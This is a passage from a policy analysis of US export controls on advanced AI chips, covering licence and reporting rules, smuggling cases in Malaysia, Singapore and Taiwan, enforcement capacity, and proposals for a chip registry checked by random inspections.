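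The licence requirement seems to have no minimum quantity. BIS removed an earlier exception for small amounts of computing, and most of the remaining exceptions don't apply, so a company in Kuala Lumpur generally needs a licence for a single server. For small buyers, the lack of a minimum matters far more than the 12 million TPP limit.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Holland & Knight reports that sales there need a licence unless everyone involved is on a list of approved organisations. According to A&O Shearman, BIS will presume approval for the Emirates, as it does for most countries in two other groups that it watches for security or missile-related reasons. The Emirates are an American partner and have many AI data centres, so there is a case for approving sales quickly. But Iran has obtained American servers through Dubai before, and Dubai is still a more natural route for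 an Iranian buyer than Brazil is. A presumption of approval is safe only if officials examine unfamiliar companies closely before applying it.

India is a more serious gap. The United States treats it as a close partner for export purposes, so AI chips generally don't need a licence to go there. Dell could sell another 1,111 servers to a Mumbai drug company without one, as long as it didn't know they were going on to Russia. The onward shipment would break American law, but India did not stop the earlier shipments. Commerce could add India to the list of five, though this would do considerable diplomatic damage.

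### What the monthly reports contain

An exporter can ship to the five countries without a licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters in the United States or belongs to a group that does. The exporter must report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month, under a new section of the regulations, 743.10. National Law Review lists the report's contents, and the last column of the table below shows how much each item would help an investigator.

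| Field | What BIS learns | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Who sold, who bought and who is supposed to own them | Whether a hidden owner stands behind them |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Where the chips should be and who should use them | Whether they arrived and stayed there |
| Export classification | Which legal category the goods belong to | Which particular machines they are |
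| Product name and SKU (the seller's code for a model) | The model, such as an eight-chip H200 server | Which unit of that model |
| TPP | How fast the chips are | Whether anyone is using them |
| Quantity | How many the company bought | Which ones |
| Transaction date | When the sale took place | When a later, unreported sale took place |

The list has no serial number, so the reports identify products and quantities but not individual chips. Suppose an American company reports 100 servers for its data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and police later find a server of the same model in Tehran. Investigators couldn't tell from the report whether it is one of the 100. They would have to ask the server maker, which probably recorded the serial numbers when it shipped the machines. Those records would identify the first buyer, but might not identify later owners if the server changed hands several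 times.

BIS can still add up the reports and licences for each buyer to tell an inspector how many machines to look for. Nobody in government seems to have made that check for Megaspeed until it was too late. In principle, the records should be fairly complete within the five countries, because a lawful transfer of new or used chips will usually need either a licence or a report. They will miss chips that arrived before 19 November and haven't moved, and any that smugglers sell. But BIS would know much more about Malaysia than it does about most other countries.

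Adding serial numbers would cost sellers little, since server makers already use them for warranties and repairs. BIS also has a precedent in section 743.2, an older provision that requires reports after shipment on certain high-performance computers sent to a specified group of countries, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

The exemption for American companies is sensible because courts can reach their assets and executives in the United States. But the alleged smugglers in Tampa and Houston also used American companies. A shell like Hao Global, with a vacant office in Texas, might claim to be setting up a Malaysian branch and have servers delivered there without a licence. If it bought them on 1 March, the report would be due on 1 April, leaving a month to move them. Limiting the exemption to companies with audited accounts and a history of running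 data centres would close this route with little effect on the large cloud providers.

### A non-state group with a Singapore company

An extremist group could set up a company in Singapore with a local director and shareholder, and use it to rent 64 H100s. The data centre would ask whether anyone in China, Russia or another D:5 country owns or controls the company, and the truthful answer would be no. The rule would not require a licence even for 10,000 chips, because it depends on the user's nationality, not on what the user intends to do. Sanctions on designated terrorist groups might still apply, but someone would first have to discover who was behind the company.

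The group would have a harder time buying a server. As a Singapore company, it would need an export licence, and an official would review its business and stated use. The official might reject a new company with no employees, but would probably approve a small engineering firm that has existed for years and secretly works for the group. The group could also order from a country without a licence requirement, or rent a server under the firm's name without applying for a licence.

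The limit of 757 chips has a similar effect for smaller sanctioned states. Under this rule alone, a front company that admitted to belonging to North Korea could rent enough chips to run dozens of copies of a large open-weight model. But American sanctions forbid US companies to serve North Korean or Iranian customers at all, and foreign providers that serve them risk being sanctioned too. The front company would therefore hide its nationality, and the data centre would have less reason to look closely at a small account. The rule requires sellers and data centres to check customers partly to establish whether they are over the limit. A data centre with only 500 H100s can't exceed it, so its suppliers have little reason to demand a thorough inquiry.

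Lowering the limit to eight chips would require licences for almost every business customer from a D:5 country and flood BIS with applications, without exposing the hidden customers. It would make more sense to keep the licence limit and require a basic identity check for smaller accounts, perhaps for anyone renting a full server for more than a few days. The check would slightly inconvenience honest customers but give investigators a name to start from.

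### The Diffusion Rule it replaced

The November rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips across most of the world, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the parameters of some powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This caused confusion because the Diffusion Rule had also moved an older control to a new place in the regulations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS had to issue guidance confirming that companies headquartered in D:5 countries still needed a licence, wherever they were located.

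The Diffusion Rule would have made officials count the chips going to countries in the middle tier, because each had an allocation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS would presume approval up to a country's cap and denial above it. Large cloud companies could have obtained a general approval if they limited where they put their chips. The conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile allowed such a company to place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country off the list. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. To comply, a company would have had to know where its chips were. One with 400,000 H100s, for example, could have put no more than 28,000 in Malaysia.

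The Diffusion Rule was looser for small buyers. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception that let each recipient get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, an amount that supposedly did not "present significant national security risks". That equals 1,699 H100s, which could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in about ten weeks. DeepSeek released that model 11 months after the rule came out. Under the November rule, a buyer in Malaysia needs a licence for even one server.

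The Diffusion Rule would have been stricter for a buyer in India. Its yearly exception allowed one recipient to get up to 212 eight-chip H100 servers without a licence. If the rule had been in force in 2024, the Mumbai company would have used up its allowance in about a month at the average pace of its shipments to Russia, and Dell would then have needed a licence to keep supplying it. The company could have spread its orders among several front companies, but that would have taken extra work.

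The rule's control on model parameters would not have helped against small groups. The official BIS text covers advanced "closed-weight" models and excludes open-weight models, which a group with a single server is most likely to use.

### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China outright. It stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export the H200, equivalent chips and slower ones, and began to consider each application separately. The Federal Register version of the rule requires enough supply for American customers and forbids diverting factory capacity from them to make the chips for China. An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its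 remote users so that blacklisted organisations can't rent the chips. An independent tester in the United States must examine the chips before export.

The two rules are somewhat inconsistent. A Chinese company with a licence could own 10,000 H200s in Shenzhen, but a Malaysian data centre that rents it 800 of the same chip needs a separate authorisation. This makes some sense because the November rule also covers much faster chips, such as the B300, which the January rule keeps out of China. Rental restrictions are also more useful if Washington wants to decide which Chinese companies get American computing power and how much.

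For tracking, however, the H200s in Malaysia are better than H200s in China. Inspectors can visit them with the local government's help, the owner needs American suppliers, and a provider can cut off a user within minutes. Once chips are in China, Washington has to rely largely on the buyer's promises. The buyer could resell some of the chips to Russia or North Korea, and American officials would be unlikely to find out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the H200 policy creates "ambiguity and enforcement challenges", though it also calls remote access a path of least resistance for restricted users.

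The testing condition, unlike the monthly reports, offers a chance to record the chips' serial numbers, because the tester has access to every shipment before it leaves. If a recorded chip later appeared in Pyongyang, investigators would know which Chinese company had bought it, and BIS could refuse that company's next application.

### Can BIS do the work?

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before. The money pays for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Megaspeed's estimated imports of Nvidia hardware were worth about 20 times that budget. In 2024, BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad, including the six in Asia. It completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 financial year, covering all kinds of goods.

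The new rule adds a good deal of work for BIS, which has to examine licence applications from five more countries, read the monthly reports and judge whether data centres' customer checks are adequate. BIS was already struggling before the rule. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stalled. If the five countries had 3,000 buyers, visiting each one once a year would take twice as many checks as BIS made worldwide in 2023.

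Doing more checks would not necessarily improve their quality. The officers who visited Megaspeed and Super Micro's customer would have benefited from a list of serial numbers to compare with the electronics of a running server. BIS could provide that with a better form and a few programmers. It could also have its analysts look for new companies whose purchases grow suddenly, which costs much less than flying officers to Kuala Lumpur. But experienced analysts are hard to hire on a government salary when chip companies and law firms want the same people.

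Paying informants is another way to help a small agency catch more smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would give people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of any resulting fines the government collects. BIS can generally fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. For the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025, the largest possible fine would be about $1 billion, and the informant's share of it would be at least $100 million. About 100 workers were supposed to help set up the dummy servers, and a reward that large might well have led one of them to report the scheme.

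The incentive to report the sale of a single server is smaller but still real. A sale worth $270,000 could lead to a fine of $540,000 and a reward of $54,000 to $162,000, which is several years' wages for a warehouse worker in much of Southeast Asia. But fewer people know about a small sale, and they may all be taking part in it. The reward also depends on the government collecting the fine. If the only guilty company is a shell in Hong Kong with an empty bank account, the informant gets nothing. A fixed minimum reward, paid for useful information whether or not anyone pays a fine, would suit small cases better, but BIS would then receive more false and malicious tips and need more staff to sort them.

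### Delays, paperwork and Chinese chips

The most obvious cost is lost rental income. A server that rents for $2 per chip-hour could earn about $23,000 in 60 days, or 8.5 percent of a $270,000 purchase price. A Malaysian company that waits two months for a licence loses that income, while an American competitor in the same city can receive its servers at once and report them the following month. The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage, which may help explain why its costs fall so heavily on foreign ones. Favouring American companies also makes tracking easier, since BIS can reach them more easily, but governments in the region will understandably resent it.

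Data centres also have to ask their customers about ownership, keep the answers and share enough of them with their suppliers. A large provider can assign staff to this, but a small one may find it cheaper to refuse foreign customers or to buy chips that carry no such obligations. Some honest companies outside the data centre business face delays too. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for chip designers in countries such as Israel, whose advanced chips may now need a licence to leave the factory unless BIS has already approved the designer.

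American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that limits on remote access would probably slow adversaries' military and AI development, but would also hold back innovation in the United States. The harm to innovation is plausible, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. But when Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can sell a server that can't go to Jakarta to a buyer in Dallas instead. Nvidia will lose more if demand weakens and it needs every customer.

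The argument about Chinese chips is harder to settle. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and he blamed the export controls. Restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and each customer helps Huawei improve its chips and software. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that Washington repeatedly underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. It cites a phone Huawei released in 2023 with a more advanced processor than the controls were supposed to allow, and notes that developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

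There is also good evidence that many buyers don't regard Chinese chips as an equal substitute. Smugglers could sell a B300 server in China for about $1 million in April 2026, a price that few would pay if they could get something as good from Huawei. Huawei's supply was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was making millions of chips. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but China's own developers will want most of it. The Chinese government was also urging companies to avoid the H20 when the United States was willing to allow its sale, so American suppliers would have lost some of those customers even under looser rules.

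If a Malaysian data centre switched to Huawei, tracking would become harder even if the lost sale was insignificant to Nvidia. The data centre's chips would not appear in American reports or respond to American landmarks, and the supplier would have no duty to ask BIS about the next buyer. For a sanctioned state or a criminal group, a good supply of second-hand Huawei servers would be more useful than any loophole in the November rule. This risk is a reason to keep licensing quick for honest buyers in the five countries, but a much weaker reason to skip identity checks. A check takes days, while a company that has already planned its data centre around Nvidia's software would need months to change.

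By 4 December the rule had been in force for 15 days, too short to show whether buyers were switching. The first monthly reports had been due on 1 December.

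## Controls in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

American licences and reports cover a server's journey to Southeast Asia, but the host countries hold most of the records of what happens next. Diverted chips often pass through Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia because legitimate trade does too. Taiwan makes the chips and assembles many of the servers. Many multinational companies place and pay for their orders in Singapore, which accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, yet its government says only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips physically went there, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Malaysia has the buildings and power to run the servers. Servers that leave Taiwan for Malaysia on a Singapore company's invoice therefore look like ordinary business. The Tampa defendants allegedly used Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fox Business'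 *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*.

### Records that stop at the border

Customs officers receive declarations that name the goods and their supposed destination. American investigators can buy some of this trade data, but they can't demand the original papers or question the person who signed them. The host governments also keep the company registers and approve data centres, and they can ask for electricity figures.

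Local records can reveal errors in American ones. When Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in November 2026, it said three of the seven were Malaysian. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) counted only two. The third was Indonesian and did not run or rent a data centre in Malaysia.

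Malaysian filings also show that one of the two, MSFusion, now belongs to a company in the Cayman Islands, so an investigator would need help from there to find the people behind it. Loans can also provide clues. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its equipment as security to Apex, which Alibaba owns. Lenders normally want to know what their security consists of and where it is, so investigators could ask Apex for a list of the equipment.

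No host country can track the chips' whole route. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that his investigators knew some suspicious servers had gone on to Malaysia, but not whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to his ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He had asked Malaysia and the United States for the missing information.

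### Malaysia's export permit and its planned disclosure law

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or to move them through the country. The legal basis is a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

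MITI says the permit applies to all exports of these chips, but it relies on a section that depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. A trader caught without a permit might argue that he suspected nothing. Putting the chips on the strategic list should remove that defence. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) reports that the ministry was considering this.

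Smugglers are unlikely to apply for export permits, but the requirement lets Malaysian officials act under their own law, without first proving that someone broke American law. It also helps them estimate how many chips are still in the country. If customs records show 10,000 chips arriving and permits cover 500 leaving, 9,500 should remain. Malaysia can't easily check that figure, because it requires no import permits and has not made data centres report how many chips they hold.

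On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a planned law that would make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were already running. The government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027. Data centres will have to declare only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), so one that switched to Huawei chips would have none to declare.

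Electricity use is a rough check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that different chips draw different amounts of power, that they often run below their rated maximum, and that cooling and other equipment also use power. A reading could still give reason to question a very large buyer, as Megaspeed's power contracts might have. But at a site with 1,000 servers, one missing server would lower the reading by only about 0.1%, and extra cooling on a warm afternoon could easily hide that drop.

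Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for power that they reserve but don't use, mainly to stop companies from booking capacity years in advance. This would make it more expensive to use an empty data centre as cover for smuggling. Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose serial numbers or accept inspections, and the law would be much weaker without these requirements.

Data centres may not know who uses the chips they house, because some rent out only space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. In late November, MITI still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Yet about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to estimates by people in the industry cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia's contracts are stricter than Malaysian law on this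 point. The same article reports that the company makes its cloud partners supply some customer information and limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

Malaysia was slow to investigate Speedmatrix. On 10 November, Johari said there was no credible evidence against it and no formal request from abroad. On 12 November, he said that some data-centre tenants had imported chips and then re-exported them, and the next day MITI announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any. Yet on 18 November, Johari said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that any tenant had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. He said accusers would have to produce the shipping manifests because "we cannot simply accuse" (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

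Requiring documents before opening an investigation is a poor rule, because a smuggler will file a false manifest or none at all, though a court should certainly require them before convicting anyone. Malaysian customs officers are also much better placed than American ones to find a false manifest.

### Singapore's fraud charges

After an anonymous tip-off, Singapore police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over lies allegedly told to get servers. The men were Alan Wei, chief executive of the technology group Aperia; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, who allegedly controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life.

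Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and the group's finance chief, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. Police also accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million (US$43 million), and they have barred its sale.

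The three men's cases had not reached a verdict by mid-November 2026, more than 20 months after the first charges. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that Wei's lawyer calls the charges misguided. The case has grown to five people and six companies. On 13 November, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese national, over two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* gives his next court date as 4 January 2027. If each server held eight chips, which the police have not said, the total would be 7,336 chips, nearly as many as went from India to Russia in 2024.

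To prove the fraud charge, prosecutors have to show that Aperia lied about who would use the servers. They don't have to trace any servers to China, which is the hardest part of a smuggling case. The same charge could apply to the purchase of one server for any destination, but it requires a victim who was deceived. If the seller never asked who would use the server, there may have been no lie. And if one of the seller's managers knew the truth, as prosecutors allege in the American case against Super Micro's co-founder, a defendant could argue that nobody deceived the company.

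The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, in June 2025 and took her passport. In February 2026, they concluded that they had too little evidence to link her to inaccurate declarations about servers. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

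### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number of defendants at eight and says they include senior managers at the Taiwan branches of international companies. Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), citing the Associated Press, says one defendant is from Nvidia and two are from Super Micro. No court has yet tested these allegations.

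At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s, enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in about two months. The other 56 would hold 448 more, so whether the authorities or a reseller has them matters a great deal to smaller buyers.

The alleged involvement of employees is more worrying than the quantity. An employee of the chip designer or the server maker may know which orders compliance staff examine and what answers satisfy them. Singapore's approach treats the supplier as the victim, which would be awkward if the supplier's own employees were involved. Taiwan can prosecute the export itself because it has its own licensing system for strategic technology.

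### How the three compare

Malaysia has the widest power over chips that leave the country, since its permit covers transit as well as sales. Singapore has publicised the heaviest penalties of the three, up to 20 years in prison for each fraud charge and up to 10 for each money-laundering charge. Malaysia has promised "strict legal action" and calls false customs information a serious offence. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act has set a maximum of five years for unlicensed exports of strategic goods to restricted destinations, though the Keelung defendants may face other charges. Long maximum sentences probably deter less than a good chance of being caught, and most of these investigations seem to have started after the servers had left.

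Malaysia will have the best data if its disclosure law passes, because it will know what should be in each data centre. Singapore's strength is financial evidence, such as company accounts and bank transfers. Taiwan can record serial numbers at the best time, when servers leave the factory.

All three have had difficulty working with the United States, though not always through their own fault. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received little American help with its Megaspeed investigation. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said of his government's requests that "not all of it was forthcoming". *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that when the Straits Times asked the Justice Department about this, the department only referred it to an old press release. American prosecutors may have been protecting their own cases, but Singapore can hardly prove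 that a declaration was false if the United States holds the evidence. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that neither Singapore nor the United States had formally asked his country for help over Megaspeed. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, which makes it harder to bring Super Micro's Steven Chang before an American court.

### What the host countries stand to lose

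Data centres are a large part of Malaysia's recent growth. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that, in its worst case, the American restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. The loss would be noticeable but small, since the government expects the economy to grow by about 5 percent in 2026.

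The losses would be uneven. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. But Malaysian builders work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which the new US licence requirement largely spares. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) quotes analysts who expect these companies to gain ground on operators with Chinese customers.

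Sovereignty also matters. MITI says that Malaysia "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", and Wong says much the same about Singapore. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, with 17.7 percent of its trade in 2025. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that an opposition member of parliament, Wan Ahmad Fayhsal, asked whether a trade agreement with Washington would oblige Malaysia to join future American sanctions on China. One article of the agreement covers alignment on export controls. Taiwan has less reason to regard the controls as another country's policy, because China claims the island and the Chinese army might use the chips against it.

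In practice, Malaysia and Singapore help more than these statements suggest. Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies, and its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "we will comply" with the new rules. Singapore is working on an arrangement that would let the United States enforce its controls itself. This may suit both governments, since American officials could carry out inspections and Singapore would not have to police trade with China for them.

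### The American reply

Washington argues that buyers of American technology must accept American conditions. Malaysia largely concedes this, since Johari has said that data centres must follow US rules if they want advanced US chips. The United States is also no longer willing to wait for local enforcement. AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* reports that in January 2025, US lawmakers called for strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, and singled out Singapore. Commerce added its threat of import restrictions with the November 2026 rule.

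The threat is credible because Malaysia is still negotiating to keep American tariffs on its goods at or below 19 percent. Pressure has probably worked already, since Malaysia introduced its export permit after American complaints. But a government under pressure may do only what Washington can see, such as announcing a law or circulating a blacklist. Washington also has to share information that helps customs officers decide which shipments to inspect, and Singapore says it has not done so reliably.

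### Would they act faster against other buyers?

Host countries would probably act more readily against sales to North Korea. Malaysia objects to "unilateral" controls, but UN Security Council sanctions bind every member state. A 2017 resolution forbids selling North Korea industrial machinery in two customs categories that include computers and chips. Malaysia and Singapore also have little trade with North Korea to lose. In 2021, Malaysia extradited a North Korean businessman, Mun Chol Myong, to the United States on money-laundering charges, and North Korea broke off diplomatic relations. Singapore's courts have jailed traders for supplying North Korea with luxury goods.

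The position is less clear for Iran, because Russia and China reject as invalid the UN sanctions that returned in September 2025. Russia is under no UN sanctions, because it can veto them. Singapore chose to restrict exports of electronics and computers to Russia in 2022, while Malaysia says it recognises only UN sanctions. The B300 servers that Foshan Runli advertised to Russian customers were supposedly in Malaysia. Exporting them without a permit would break Malaysian law whatever their destination, but Malaysia would have no sanctions of its own to justify refusing a permit.

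Terrorist groups threaten the host countries, so police there have a strong reason to act. They can also arrest members of a group that never moves its server abroad, which American export officials can't do. But they would first have to find the server. A front company that kept one server in an ordinary office would need no Malaysian permit to import it, and the planned disclosures cover only data centres. Police would most likely learn of it from a tip-off, as Singapore did with the Aperia servers.

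## A registry of chips with random inspections

A chip registry is a database that records each AI chip, its owner and every later transfer. Police could use it to look up the owner of any AI server, so they would depend less on tip-offs. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep such a record. Researchers have proposed registries since 2023, usually with inspections of randomly chosen chips to check that the records are accurate.

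### How the proposal shrank

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a registry of chips as part of a system for detecting secret training runs. Inspectors would read activity logs on a random sample of chips, so they would need to know which chips existed and who owned them. The "chip owner directory" would begin at the factory. Counting the output seemed feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. The directory would then maintain a chain of custody, an unbroken record of which company was responsible for each wafer or chip. If any disappeared, the most recent holder would be liable.

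In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald adapted the idea to smuggling. BIS would collect the data as a condition of export licences that it would normally approve. Every two weeks it would draw some chip IDs at random, and the owners would have to produce those chips at short notice. Fist and Grunewald preferred measures that work wherever the chips end up, because they were also worried about Russia and about terrorist and criminal groups.

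In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These companies keep good records, so the registry could start quickly. But it would miss most of the trade in which chips have allegedly disappeared, because it would leave out Dell, Super Micro, and the distributors and small cloud companies that buy from them. Belfield would add a chain of custody and random audits of suppliers in a later phase.

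By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had proposed a more modest notification rule, which BIS could introduce without more money or new powers, and drafted the legal text. An owner would report moving or selling more than 100 items within three months if a foreign place or company was involved. They now recommended signal checks instead of random inspections, because they thought smugglers could fool manual checks too easily.

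Their draft counts items, not chips, and the export category it names covers whole servers. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, a company could sell 100 servers every three months without telling BIS. Those servers would hold 800 chips, enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in about five months. BIS could fix this by counting chips.

The proposals also allow exemptions for small purchases. Shavit would allow one for individuals as long as they bought only a small fraction of the chips. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection, on a similar condition. That would exempt a single H100 server, the purchase a small group is most likely to make.

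### One server's entries

In a working registry, Nvidia would enter each chip's ID before the chip left the packaging plant, and the server maker would record which eight chips went into which server. The ID should be read electronically from the chip rather than from a sticker, because stickers can be moved, as the alleged Super Micro conspirators did with a hair dryer. The number of chips with a current owner should always equal the number made minus those scrapped or lost.

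Suppose Dell sells a server to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to an engineering firm. Under the Grunewald and Fist draft, Dell would report its sale and the distributor would report the resale. Each report would give the serial number, the product name, the dates of the transfer, and the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever runs the new location. The owner would also report moving a server between its own buildings. Leasing the server would not count as a change of ownership, but selling the firm might. If selling the firm did not count, a smuggler could buy a company that already owned servers, and the registry would show no change.

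The draft requires a report only from the old owner. The registry should also ask the new owner to confirm each sale within a few days, because a dishonest distributor could otherwise name a buyer that knows nothing about the sale.

Owners should also have to report the chips they scrap. The draft asks whether an item is lost but doesn't mention scrapped chips, so the registry would gradually fill with dead ones. Owners should have to return a dead chip or prove that they destroyed it. Otherwise, smugglers would declare their chips broken. An American supercomputing centre recorded a failure rate of about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 1,000 chips should lose four or five a year, and if it reports 100, BIS should visit. A company that reports a fire in its only server is much harder to judge.

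When a chip can't be found, the last recorded holder has to explain what happened to it. CNAS proposes letting BIS investigate that holder and any previous ones, visit the site, and temporarily bar the company from buying controlled goods. This gives an honest seller a reason to report a sale promptly, because it remains responsible for the chip until it does. These penalties do little to a shell company that has already closed. A refundable deposit would be harder to escape. If the deposit were 10 percent of the price, the buyer of a $270,000 server would leave $27,000 with the seller and get it back after passing an inspection. But a government or a rich smuggler could accept losing the deposit.

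### How many chips must an inspector check?

If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing, a chip chosen at random has a chance of 1 − *m* of being present. The chance that all the chips in a sample of *n* are present is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector has to reduce that chance to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m)

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, this comes to just over 298, so the inspector needs 299 checks. The table applies the calculation to a registry of one million chips.

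| Chips missing | Share of the registry | Checks needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 29,500 |
| 8 | 0.0008% | about 312,000 |

The bottom two rows assume that an inspector who checks so many chips would not check any of them twice. If eight chips are missing, each has a chance of about 1 − *n*/1,000,000 of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all eight are left out is that number to the power of eight. The chance of missing all eight falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 312,000. The simpler formula would give 374,000.

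Random inspection can therefore detect large diversions with few checks. If the 7,984 chips that went from India to Russia had been in a registry of a million, 374 checks would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. CNAS accepts a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 10,000 missing chips, which takes 229 checks every six months, or about 460 a year. If the registry grows to ten million chips, 10,000 is a tenth as large a share, and the number of checks rises to about 5,000 a year. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* gives the same figure and explains that the target is as high as 10,000 missing chips because the most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks.

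Shavit's calculations for training runs follow the same pattern. To catch a run about half the size of GPT-4's among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check 771 chips a year. For a run 13 times larger, they would need to check only 60, because the larger run would leave traces on many more chips.

Random inspections are nearly useless against a small group. If inspectors checked 500 chips a year, they would have a 0.4 percent chance of picking one of the eight from a missing server. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would have to check 312,000 chips, which would mean visiting almost every owner, because a random sample that large would include chips from about 119,000 of the 125,000 servers. CNAS estimates that an inspection costs $200 and that an officer who costs $300,000 a year can do 1,000 of them annually. Searching for one missing server would therefore cost about $156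 million, or two-thirds of BIS's 2026 budget.

A small state that wants hundreds of chips is in between. If 750 were missing from the million, 500 checks a year would have a 31 percent chance of finding at least one of them. That may deter a distributor who plans to stay in business for ten years, but probably not a front company that plans to close in six months.

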